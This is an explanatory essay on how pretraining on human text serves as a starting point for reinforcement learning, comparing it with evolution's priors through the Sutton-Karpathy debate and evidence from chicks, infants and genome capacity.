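# Pretraining on Human Text as a Substitute for Evolution's Priors

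## What are pretraining and reinforcement learning, and why is starting from nothing hard?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages. In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. The result is called a base model. Developers then train it further, and much of this later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The order matters because RL tends to fail on a system that starts by acting at random.

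Animals do not start from a random state either, because evolution has shaped a newborn's brain before the animal has any experience. This is why Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has described pretraining as a crude stand-in for evolution. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, thinks that copying people is the wrong way to begin. Who is right depends on how much a starting point helps, which can partly be calculated.

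### Predicting the next token

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Developers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and use calculus to compute the gradient, which shows how much and in which direction the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. A training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of data. If the gradient is zero, the weights don't change.

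Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program then looks up which token the human writer actually used:

loss = −log p(actual next token | text so far)

The loss is zero when a model gives the actual token a probability of 1, 0.69 (in natural logarithms) when it gives a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gives one in a hundred. An untrained network that assigns equal probability to 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5 per token. It can lower its average loss over trillions of tokens only by giving more probability to what people wrote, which requires learning grammar, facts, and some of the ways arguments and computer programs usually continue.

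Pretraining is imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce what people did in a given situation without scoring the consequences. Here, the situation is the text so far, and the action to copy is the next token. If the writer made a mistake in a sum, the model achieves the lowest loss by repeating it.

A great practical advantage of imitation is that every token provides a correction, and the correction is largest where the model is most wrong. If the network gives the correct token probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is −(1 − p), so the correction is close to its maximum when p is close to zero. A random network can therefore start learning at once, provided that somebody has already written the text.

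### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards without being given the right answers. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) set out the usual terms in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. The system observes a state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A language model fits this scheme without any change to the network. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the probabilities the model learned by prediction already form a policy.

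The basic rule for improving a policy is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ R × ∇ log π(actions) ]

Here J is the expected reward, R is the reward for one attempt, π(actions) is the probability that the policy gave to the actions it took, ∇ is the gradient, and E is the average over attempts. In practice, after each attempt the program computes the change to the weights that would make the same actions more likely, then multiplies that change by the reward. An attempt with a reward of 1 therefore makes its actions more likely, but an attempt with a reward of 0 contributes nothing, so if every attempt scores 0, the weights do not change.

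Scoring failures as −1 does not rescue the method. Probabilities must add up to one, so when all attempts receive the same score the pushes cancel out on average. Many current methods for language models make this explicit by comparing attempts with one another. In the version that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model answers the same question several times, each answer earns 1 or 0, and an "advantage" takes the place of the raw reward:

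advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all the scores are identical, none differs from the average, so every advantage is zero. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that this happens both when a question is hopeless and when it is trivial. With a chance p of success on each of G attempts, the probability of identical scores is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. The paper also derives an upper bound on the size of the gradient that is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 1/2 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. This kind of training therefore needs tasks that the system already solves some of the time.

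### Ten choices in a row

Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, and gives a reward of 1 only if all ten are right. A policy that picks at random succeeds once in 10¹⁰ (10 billion) tries. At a thousand tries per second, the first success would take about four months on average, and training would not change the policy until then. A policy that is right half the time at each step succeeds about once in 2¹⁰ (1,024) tries, or roughly once a second at the same speed. Each success makes all ten of its choices more likely, so the next success comes sooner.

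The random policy faces the cold-start problem. A system acting at random almost never earns a reward, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce. The two policies differ in their prior, in the broad sense of whatever a learner brings to a task before it has any experience of it. The policy with the better prior still gets half its choices wrong and fails the task more than 99.9% of the time. But it is five times as accurate at each of ten steps, so it succeeds nearly ten million (5¹⁰) times as often.

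The same compounding limits how much a prior can help. If the task has twenty choices, a policy that is right half the time at each step succeeds only about once in a million tries. To get back to one success in 1,024 tries, it would need to be right 71% of the time at each step.

The example also allows a direct comparison with imitation. If only one sequence of choices is correct and the policy gives it probability P, then the expected reward is simply P, and

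∇P = P × ∇ log P

Imitation learning follows the term ∇ log P when someone demonstrates the correct sequence. Reinforcement learning pushes the weights in the same direction, but its expected push per attempt is only P times as large. For the random policy, it takes 10 billion attempts on average to match the push from one demonstration.

The task is hard partly because correct choices aren't rewarded as they are made. If they were, random guessing would solve it in about a hundred guesses. But trustworthy intermediate rewards are hard to find, and methods that try to estimate them can also fail when the model never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a map with ten branches, each ten points long, and asked for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The model never found it, and its success rate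 stayed at zero under all four RL methods they tried, including two that assign credit to intermediate steps. Those two methods estimate credit by continuing an attempt from some midpoint and counting how often it succeeds, and there were no successes to count. All four methods worked on a map with three branches of three points, where the model began with about 20% success.

Adding easier maps, with five branches of five points, eventually let the model solve the hard one under the plain right-or-wrong reward. When the easier maps had only two branches, or branches only two points long, the model learned shortcuts that didn't help on the hard map. This was one small model on one artificial puzzle, so the percentages will not carry over to other settings, but the policy gradient does predict the model's failure without easier maps.

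It is worth noticing that this model had already been through pretraining. A prior is good or bad for a particular task, and a pretrained model faces a cold start of its own wherever it never succeeds. *Wan-R1* (2026) reports a similar case with a video-generating model that had to solve mazes. The base model almost never produced an exact solution, reinforcement learning applied directly gave poor results, and the researchers first had to train it on worked examples. (A flat line of zeros can also have a duller cause. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, puts the code that extracts the model's answer among the first things to check.)

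### Two meanings of "prior"

In its older, statistical sense, a "prior" is a belief that someone holds before seeing the evidence. A person might think it 90% likely that a coin is fair, toss it fifty times, and revise the figure. That belief is about the coin, and it can be wrong. Neural network researchers also use "prior" for the initial setting of the weights. These weights are where training starts, so they are judged by how quickly training reaches a useful setting from there, not by whether they are true.

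A base model can be confusing because it can serve as both a predictor and a policy. As a predictor, it may give a token a probability of 0.5, which works as a belief about what the writer put next, and we can check that belief against the document. When the same network is used as a policy, the 0.5 becomes a tendency to act, so the model outputs that token half the time. An accurate predictor is not necessarily a useful policy. For example, a model that perfectly predicted beginners' chess moves would play badly if we used those predictions to choose its moves.

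Errors also have different consequences. Evidence from any source can correct a mistaken belief, but a policy that learns only from its own attempts gets evidence only about the actions it tries. In the ten-choice task, a policy might be right 90% of the time on each of the first nine choices and never pick the correct option on the tenth. It would always get zero reward, which wouldn't show which choice was wrong. The comparison between pretraining and evolution is mostly about priors as starting positions, which can be valuable even if much of the text behind them was false.

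### Outer and inner loops

One way to get a good starting point is to use a slow outer loop to shape a learner, which then does its own learning in an inner loop. For animals, the outer loop is evolution and the inner loop is a lifetime of learning. Animals whose inborn brains serve them well leave more offspring, so the starting point improves over many generations, even though what an animal learns does not change its genes. An engineer could copy this literally by training thousands of networks from different initial weights and breeding from the ones that learned best. This would take a huge amount of computation, because each step of the outer loop requires complete runs of the inner one. Pretraining avoids this computation by adjusting the weights directly to reduce the next-token loss, and never tests how well a network with those weights goes on to learn. In an October 2025 interview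 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that animals have an "outer loop of evolution" and that AI developers are not running that process.

### From Universe to present-day computer agents

Karpathy had run into the cold-start problem himself. In December 2016 OpenAI released a platform for training agents on a thousand games, websites and other programs, which the agents saw as screen pixels and controlled with a virtual keyboard and mouse. The announcement, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), describes the standard practice then, which was to start agents from scratch and "let them twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". Karpathy's own project was an agent that would operate web pages, and he later told Patel that the work came "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random gets rewards too rarely to learn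 from them, however much computing it uses. In his view, the agent lacked the internal representations that a language model acquires in pretraining.

Learning from scratch worked a little better in 2016 than Karpathy's summary suggests. OpenAI reported that a starter agent learned the video game Pong in about an hour and played it far better than people could at the same speed, and that reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games. Pong awards a point every time a player misses the ball, so even a clumsy agent soon gets some signal. But on some browser tasks, agents could not find the reward by exploring, though they could learn the task by copying recordings of people, a form of imitation learning known as behavioural cloning. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built the web tasks into a dedicated research platform. They concluded that "the gap between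 agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

A few demonstrations gave web agents only a weak prior. Liu and colleagues gave agents ten demonstrations per task and then applied reinforcement learning. Some agents pressed "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes, probably because every demonstration contained that click while the boxes varied. Others repeatedly ticked and unticked the same box. On a form with five to twelve boxes to tick, this method succeeded 0% of the time. A second method, which used the demonstrations only to narrow down which kinds of action to try, succeeded 84% of the time. The demonstrations held useful information, but ten were too few for an agent to become generally competent with web forms by copying them.

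Today's computer-using agents are language models with further training, but they use the same interface as the Universe agents. OpenAI describes its later Computer-Using Agent as seeing the browser as pixels and acting through mouse and keyboard. Casey Chu worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, whose computer-use component was code-named "World of Bits 2". In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Chu said that the model must manage basic tasks before reinforcement learning begins, and that getting it there had taken two or three years.

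When asked what had changed since 2017, Chu, unlike Karpathy, credited scale, with perhaps 100,000 times as much computing in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Because the two grew together, we can't tell from the history alone how much each contributed. But the arithmetic of the ten-choice task supports Karpathy's view. Making 100,000 times as many attempts offsets only five random choices among ten options, and computer tasks can run to hundreds of steps. Chu's colleague Isa Fulford said in the same conversation that the data for reinforcement learning was "minuscule" next to the data for pretraining, which also suggests that most of the competence came before the rewards began.

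These agents now complete most of the tasks on standard tests of computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, which was trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning, scored 72.6% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit and at roughly 40 minutes per task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on the original OSWorld and 75.7% on a more demanding version that checks intermediate steps.

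## What does it mean to call pretraining a crude form of evolution?

Karpathy compares pretraining to evolution because each leaves a large network, biological or artificial, in a state from which it can start learning by reward. He does not claim that they work the same way or produce the same kind of mind. He made the comparison in October 2025 in reply to Sutton, who had called language models the wrong place to start, so Sutton's argument comes first.

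### Sutton's case

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton began his argument by saying that a language model learns to predict what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an agent needs to know what will happen if it acts. Patel objected that a system could hardly predict trillions of tokens of internet text without a model of the world. Sutton replied that the people who wrote the text have a model of the world, and that mimicking them is different from having one.

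Sutton also said that language models have no goal, and he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, but Sutton disagreed because predicting a token changes nothing in the world. He argued that without a goal, there is no right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, but a language model in conversation gets no such signal. He concluded that "you can't have prior knowledge if you don't have ground truth," because he uses "prior" to mean an initial belief about what the truth is.

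Patel pointed out that a model will predict how a user is likely to respond if we ask it to. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said the model would not change if the user then did something else. That is true of the weights of a model in use, which stay fixed. Patel then noted that the weights do change after wrong guesses in pretraining. Sutton replied that the next token is an action, something for the model to say, and so gives the model no information about how the world will respond.

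These answers are hard to reconcile. Sutton described tokens as arriving from outside when he denied that predicting them is a goal, but as the model's own actions when he denied that predicting them is prediction about the world. The first description fits pretraining, where the tokens come from a finished document and the network's output can't affect the next one. The second fits the model in use, when its output becomes part of the text it goes on to read. Sutton is right that pretraining never tests what happens when the predictions become actions.

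Pretraining is a form of supervised learning, which trains a system on examples that include the correct output. Sutton's last argument was that animals don't learn this way. In his view, an infant waving its hands has no examples of the movements it should make, so it tries things and sees what happens. Patel offered children copying words, and then schooling, as counterexamples. Sutton took back his claim that such training data never occurs in normal life, but said that nobody should base a theory on formal schooling, since squirrels learn about their world without it. He also agreed with Patel that hunters have to copy their elders to learn how to catch seals, but considered this a small addition to trial and error.

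### Is next-token prediction a kind of reinforcement learning?

Patel also replied that next-token prediction is already "very short-horizon RL". The model guesses a token, but the text has a different one, much as a child tries to say a word and gets it wrong. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, October 2025) developed the idea by treating each token as a complete episode, with a reward that depends on how well the model predicted it.

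The mathematics partly supports this. Suppose a model samples a token from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the token matches the writer's, and 0 otherwise. This is the ten-choice task cut down to one choice, so reward and imitation again push the weights in the same direction, but reward pushes much more weakly while correct guesses are rare.

The two methods would differ in another way even if the pushes were equally strong. In a one-token episode, the model's guess doesn't affect what it sees next, which is always the human writer's next words. In most reinforcement learning, an early action changes later situations, and much of what the system learns is how to deal with those changes. Sutton answered that pretraining relies on data the model will never have in its normal life, where nobody supplies the correct action. So Patel is right that the two methods are mathematically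 close, but the resemblance doesn't extend to the part of reinforcement learning that Sutton cares about most.

### Does a prior need a ground truth?

Sutton uses "prior" in the statistical sense, and in that sense his reasoning is sound, since a belief has to be about something. But pretraining does have a ground truth, which is what the writer wrote next in the document. It doesn't show whether the writer was correct or wise, which is the kind of truth Sutton wants.

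If a prior is instead a starting position for the weights, the argument fails. In the ten-choice task, the better policy would get its first reward equally soon whether its habits came from text, evolution or luck, even if the habits formed before anyone had thought of the task.

Patel makes a similar point in his follow-up. He accepts that the text only records what people were likely to say, and asks whether learning to predict it helps a model learn from ground truth later. His evidence is that pretrained models, after reinforcement learning, had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written entire working applications. Success at both tasks can be checked independently. He compares Sutton's complaint to telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop heating it because they will eventually serve it cold. The Olympiad and coding results show that reinforcement learning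 can succeed when it starts from a text-trained model. They are weaker evidence that it has to start from one, and Patel says only that nobody yet knows how to achieve such results from scratch.

Sutton told Patel that once reward defines the right thing to do, people can provide prior knowledge about it, because the learner can then check that knowledge. He also allowed that a system looking for a mathematical proof can have a goal. By these standards, a pretrained model that is then trained on mathematics with reward meets his requirements. The reward determines which answers count as right, and the pretrained weights make right answers more likely from the start. The argument about ground truth therefore applies to a base model that gets no further training, but not to using one as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

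Sutton also objects that a system's success in mathematics is weak evidence of how it would do in the physical world, because it can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to observe the consequences of actions. Rewards also cover only some of what a model does. The habits it picked up from text affect all its answers, including those nobody scores, and Sutton's question about what makes one answer better than another remains open for the unscored ones.

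Sutton's main worry seems to be how researchers behave. In another podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it need not conflict with learning in principle. But "in practice they have been enemies", because people who were fond of existing human knowledge favored it and played down learning. He expects future robots to begin with a great deal of prior knowledge. Developers would copy a robot that had already learned from experience and let the copy keep learning, so they would not have to train each new one on the internet. Sutton and Karpathy therefore agree that a learner can start with prior knowledge but disagree about where that knowledge should come from.

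### Karpathy's reply

Sutton had said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) doubts that the squirrel supports Sutton's claim that a mind can get everything from its own experience. In his view, much of what people call learning in young animals is maturation, in which the brain grows into a form largely determined by its genes. The rest, he thinks, is mostly adjustment of something powerful that was already there. His example is a newborn zebra, which could not run within an hour of birth if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random. The squirrel does learn from experience, but it starts with a brain shaped by evolution's outer loop.

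Artificial networks also have billions of weights, and Karpathy says that setting them takes a training signal dense in information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, even if the attempt runs to thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining gets a correction from every token. Evolution gave animals their starting point, but AI developers are not going to run it again, and Karpathy told Patel that he wouldn't know how. Developers do have an enormous supply of internet documents, and training a network to predict them puts what he calls soft constraints on its weights. Each token provides little information about how to set a billion numbers, but trillions of tokens together can move a network a long way from its random start. This is why he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He considers it one candidate solution to the cold-start problem, with reinforcement learning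 to follow.

The argument supports the modest conclusion that a large network needs a better starting point than random weights and that text can provide one. It doesn't show that text is the best or only source. The step about dense signals is also weaker for biology than for engineering. Patel objected in conversation with Karpathy that the genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, and Karpathy agreed that evolution must have achieved some dramatic compression. Animals therefore get a good starting point without a separate instruction for each connection. If artificial networks need a denser signal, that is because of how engineers train them.

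Karpathy's version implies that, on complicated, open-ended tasks, reinforcement learning makes progress from pretrained weights but not from random ones. The failure of his Universe agents fits this claim. An agent that learned office work from scratch with reasonable resources would be strong evidence against it. Discovering more differences between brains and language models would not, because he already accepts that different processes produced them.

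He also concedes to Sutton that animals do not do supervised learning, although he expects the point to confuse people. An animal may watch another animal do something, but nobody moves its muscles for it. The closest case he can think of is an adult holding a child's hand to show how to use a spoon, and even then the child's brain may treat the movement as one more thing to observe. He thinks the nearest equivalent in a language model to human learning from an example would be a form of reinforcement learning in which the model is given a worked solution in its input, asked to solve the problem, and rewarded for a correct answer.

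Karpathy also grants that people shape every stage of a modern language model's training. They wrote the pretraining text and curated the later examples, and engineers tune the mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. Nobody has a single algorithm that can learn from experience in the world alone, and he isn't sure that one exists. He thinks the leading labs may be too absorbed in refining their current approach, and that animals could still suggest better ideas. He thinks the bitter lesson is correct, but sees it as an ideal that developers may never fully reach. He attaches "double digit percent uncertainty" to his views on animals and the bitter lesson, but gives no figure for the comparison with evolution.

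### Ghosts and animals

In the essay that compares pretraining with evolution, Karpathy also insists that language models are nothing like animals. He calls them ghosts, meaning imperfect replicas of people, distilled from the documents people have left behind, with some further training on top. The two claims are compatible because pretraining can provide a starting point, as evolution does, but a very different one, so the minds that develop from it are different too.

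Patel adds that AI development reverses evolution's order. Evolution produced animals that learn from reward, and some of them can also choose to imitate. AI developers first make a pure imitator, then hope that enough reinforcement learning will turn it into a coherent agent with goals.

Karpathy leaves open whether further training will make ghosts steadily more like animals, so that they differ mainly in where they started, or whether the two will drift further apart for good. Even if they drift apart, ghosts could still change the world, much as aeroplanes are useful without being birds. He told Patel that he would like developers to make the models somewhat more animal-like. Because he allows for both outcomes, the distinction can't be used to predict what future models will be like. Karpathy seems aware of this. When an interviewer asked why the framing matters, Karpathy (2026), in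 *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, answered that it was "a little philosophical" and that he wasn't sure it had direct practical power. He drew from it the attitude that users should be suspicious of a system made by pretraining with reinforcement learning "bolted on top", and should find out by trial what it does well.

### Between evolution and a lifetime

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses evolution to explain a different fact, that language models need far more data than people do. Models train on trillions of tokens, and no person encounters trillions of words. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 discussion with Patel, he tentatively attributes this to the human brain starting with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, whereas a language model starts with random weights. On this account, pretraining has to supply some of what people get from evolution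 and some of what they learn for themselves. He places both pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and human learning.

Amodei also places in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its current input without changing its weights, between a person's long-term and short-term learning. A model can take in a million tokens at once, which he says would take a person days or weeks to read.

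If Amodei is right, a model needs the huge quantity of data mostly once, and should then pick up new skills quickly. Patel asked why, if a model can already learn on the fly, companies build special training environments to teach it to use Slack. Amodei replied that the purpose is to make models generalise, and that nobody is trying to cover every skill. He had seen something similar with early language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, but GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could continue a list of house sizes and prices by working out a rough trend. This reasonably explains why broad training helps, but not why models would still need so much of it after pretraining. Amodei said that he did not know the full answer.

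Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more doubtful about the comparison. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that he did not think pretraining had a human analogue. Patel suggested two, evolution and roughly the first fifteen years of life. Sutskever saw some similarity to each and said that pretraining "tries to play the role of both", but he thought the differences were big. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows far less than a model, yet understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. Evolution may also have supplied things that are hard to get from text, and Sutskever gave the role of emotions in making decisions as an example.

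Sutskever then asked how much evolution can explain people's skill at learning. He thinks it may explain a lot for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but their vision was probably already good enough at age five. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Models already outperform the average person in both, but Sutskever thinks people are still much better at learning them. He concludes that this ability probably comes from some more fundamental principle of learning, not from a complicated prior.

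A better way of learning is still a prior in the broad sense, and evolution presumably supplied it. Sutskever's argument is therefore compatible with evolution being important, but it suggests that evolution's most valuable contribution was this way of learning rather than knowledge of particular subjects. His view of pretraining is therefore less hopeful than Amodei's. If models lack a principle of learning, more text will not make them learn as people do, and developers will have to change the method. It would count against Sutskever's view if a pretrained model could master an unfamiliar branch of mathematics from as few examples as a good student needs.

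## What do evolution and culture supply before an individual learns?

Like Karpathy's newborn zebra, many animals are competent early in life. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning* that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Even the squirrel, Sutton's example of an animal that learns about the world without school, can jump from tree to tree within months. If pretraining stands in for evolution, it has to replace whatever makes these animals competent so early.

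An animal could be competent early because its brain matured into the right form, as Karpathy thinks happens in most cases, or because it learned very fast. Its age alone isn't enough to tell which happened, so experimenters have to take away the relevant experience and see whether the ability appears anyway.

### Taking the experience away

Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Zador cites experiments in which pups raised by foster mothers of another species grew up to dig like their biological parents, so they can't have copied the design from the mothers who raised them.

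The psychologist Eleanor Gibson tested depth perception with the "visual cliff", a raised platform with a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other, both covered with clear glass so that they were safe to walk on. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) reports that rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats raised in the dark walked onto both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep one over the next few days. Every step they had taken on the glass had been safe, so learning from consequences should have made them bolder. They became more cautious because their vision improved as their eyes and brains matured.

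Newly hatched chicks are especially useful for this research. They can walk almost at once, and researchers can keep them in darkness until a test begins. *When shapes are more than shapes* notes that this is impossible with human babies. Chicks also imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay close to it, so researchers can learn what a chick recognises by recording where it stands.

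Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched 765 chicks in the dark and tested each one once, within hours of hatching. At each end of a runway, a screen showed 13 moving points of light. One animation placed the points on the joints of a walking hen. Chicks spent more time near the hen than near points that moved at random or turned together like a solid object. But they had no preference between the hen and a scrambled version of it, in which each point kept its motion but started from a different position. They also had no preference between a walking hen and a walking cat, even though cats prey on chicks.

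The chicks therefore hatch preferring things that move roughly as vertebrates do, with some points staying a fixed distance apart while others shift. They have no innate picture of their mother, but the first thing that moves this way in a nest is usually a hen, and imprinting can then teach the chick what she looks like. A loose prior is enough here because it directs learning towards the right example.

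### A world where objects teleport

Chicks also seem to expect hidden objects to go on existing (object permanence). Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised chicks in chambers whose walls displayed a virtual world. In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with one moving object and nothing that could hide it. They then watched the object go behind one of two screens. All eight spent more of the next minute near the correct screen. Seven also succeeded when a screen covered the object and carried it to a new place, so they had to infer its position from the screen's movement.

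The second experiment tried to teach four of the chicks that objects can teleport. They saw an object go behind one screen and come out from behind the other thousands of times, and never saw a normal event. Four others grew up with normal events. In the test, all eight went to the screen where the object had disappeared. The teleporting was perfectly predictable, so a system that only learned the statistics of its surroundings should have gone to the other screen.

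Each experiment used only eight chicks, but the automated chambers recorded more than 700 trials per chick in the first experiment, and the individual results were clear. Wood and colleagues also cite earlier work in which chicks that saw objects jump about in plain view developed impaired object permanence. The expectation therefore seems to depend on seeing objects move normally, even if the chick never needs to see one hidden and revealed.

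The evidence on number is more contested. Rugani, Loconsole and Regolin (2017), in *A strategy to improve arithmetical performance in four day-old domestic chicks*, raised chicks with seven identical objects, then hid three behind one panel and four behind another. The four-day-old chicks could not tell three from four when the objects disappeared one by one, but they could when the objects disappeared in groups, as 2 + 1 against 2 + 2. Rugani's group had concluded from an earlier experiment that chicks, like people, associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right. Shaki and Fischer (2015), in *Newborn chicks need no number tricks*, objected that the chicks might have responded to some other property of the dots they were shown. Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues (2016), in *Response*, replied that they had controlled separately for cues such as the size of the dots and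 their total area. The dispute is mostly about whether chicks have a mental number line, a much stronger claim than that they can compare small quantities.

### What babies know

Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard and a co-author of the teleporting study, argues that people are born with at least six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each system works automatically and unconsciously, and represents a few abstract properties. The object system, for example, represents objects as solid and moving along continuous paths. She thinks children learn so quickly because these systems already capture the basic structure of what they are learning about.

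Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long babies look at things, since they look longer at what seems new to them. In one experiment, researchers showed four-month-olds a rod with its middle hidden behind a block. Once the babies lost interest, the researchers removed the block to show either one whole rod or two short pieces. If the rod had been still, the babies looked equally long at both, so they had apparently formed no view about the hidden part. If the visible ends had moved together, the babies treated the rod as a single object. Adults also use many other cues, such as matching colour and alignment, so the infant's system, which relies on motion, again seems to contain much less than the adult ability.

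Babies also notice changes in number. *Origins of Knowledge* describes infants who, after getting used to pictures of eight dots, looked longer at pictures of sixteen, even when researchers controlled for properties such as total area. *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* summarises an experiment by Karen Wynn in which four- and five-month-olds saw one Mickey Mouse figure join another. They looked longer if the result was one figure or three than if it was two, and Wynn concluded that infants can do simple arithmetic. The looking-time results have been replicated, but researchers still disagree about whether they show arithmetic or something simpler.

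The evidence that babies judge other people's behaviour is weaker. In 2007, J. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories for *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They had usable data from 567 infants, some of whom formed a comparison group that saw characters push an inanimate object up or down. Among the infants who saw a climber helped and hindered, 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found a preference, but it used a different scene and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Eleven-month-olds have also had most of a year to learn about people, so even a solid result at that age would be weak evidence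 about what evolution supplies.

The same problem affects nearly all the infant studies, because even a four-month-old has spent hundreds of hours watching objects move. The case for core knowledge is strongest where babies and chicks behave alike, because researchers can rule out visual experience in the chicks. The evidence on objects and on the preference for animate motion meets this standard fairly well, but the evidence on the judgement of helpers does not.

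### Training before birth

Even an ability present at birth may have involved something like learning. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) criticize Spelke for treating core knowledge as simply a product of evolution without explaining how it develops in each individual. One possible source of such learning is retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before an animal can see. The waves hold together and move along continuous paths, somewhat as objects do, so a developing brain could learn from them.

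Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested the idea on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They generated up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks, and trained small networks to represent images similarly if they occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other. The untrained networks had none of the structure that neuroscientists find in newborn visual systems. After training, early layers responded to the orientation of edges, later layers grouped objects by shape more than by colour, and units in later layers drew on larger areas of the image.

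The experiment shows that a genome need not describe the structure of the visual system if it can provide the right training data. Pandey and colleagues go too far in presenting this as evidence that visual structure can develop without instructions from genes, because genes still have to produce a retina that generates the right kind of waves and a brain that learns from them. Sensitivity to edges and shapes also falls far short of knowing that a hidden object still exists.

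Both sides accept that a good deal is there at birth, but they disagree about how much of it the genes specify directly. Spelke cites retinal waves in fetal mice that resemble the visual flow an animal sees as it walks, and suggests that they might create or sharpen depth perception. The teleporting study also proposes retinal waves as a source of object permanence, and suggests that a critical period may then fix it in place.

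Retinal waves are in some ways a closer biological parallel to pretraining than evolution is. They train an individual brain on a large amount of data, without reward, before it has to do anything. But the animal's own body generates the data, and the brain isn't copying anyone's behaviour.

In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained randomly initialised transformers on what a chick would see in a chamber containing one rotating object. Chicks raised in such a chamber can recognise the object from new angles, and the networks did at least as well after training on 80,000 images, equivalent to a little over two hours of continuous viewing. But the researchers passed over those images 100 times during training, and in the main comparison they then trained a simple classifier on labelled pictures of both test objects from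 eleven of the twelve viewpoint ranges, whereas the chicks had seen one object from one range. The result makes it plausible that object recognition needs less built-in structure than people assumed, but it doesn't show that the networks learned as efficiently as chicks.

### How much fits in a genome?

There is a limit to how much an animal can inherit through its genes. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so recording it takes two bits:

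3.1 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 0.8 gigabytes

A human brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing just one bit for each would take about 16,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Zador calculates that specifying where a connection leads, among 10¹¹ possible target neurons, takes about 37 bits. At 37 bits per synapse, the brain's wiring would need roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity, even if every base pair were devoted to the brain.

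Small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a complete table of their possible connections would take at most 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. The human genome is about 30 times larger than the worm's, but it has to produce a brain with hundreds of millions of times as many neurons.

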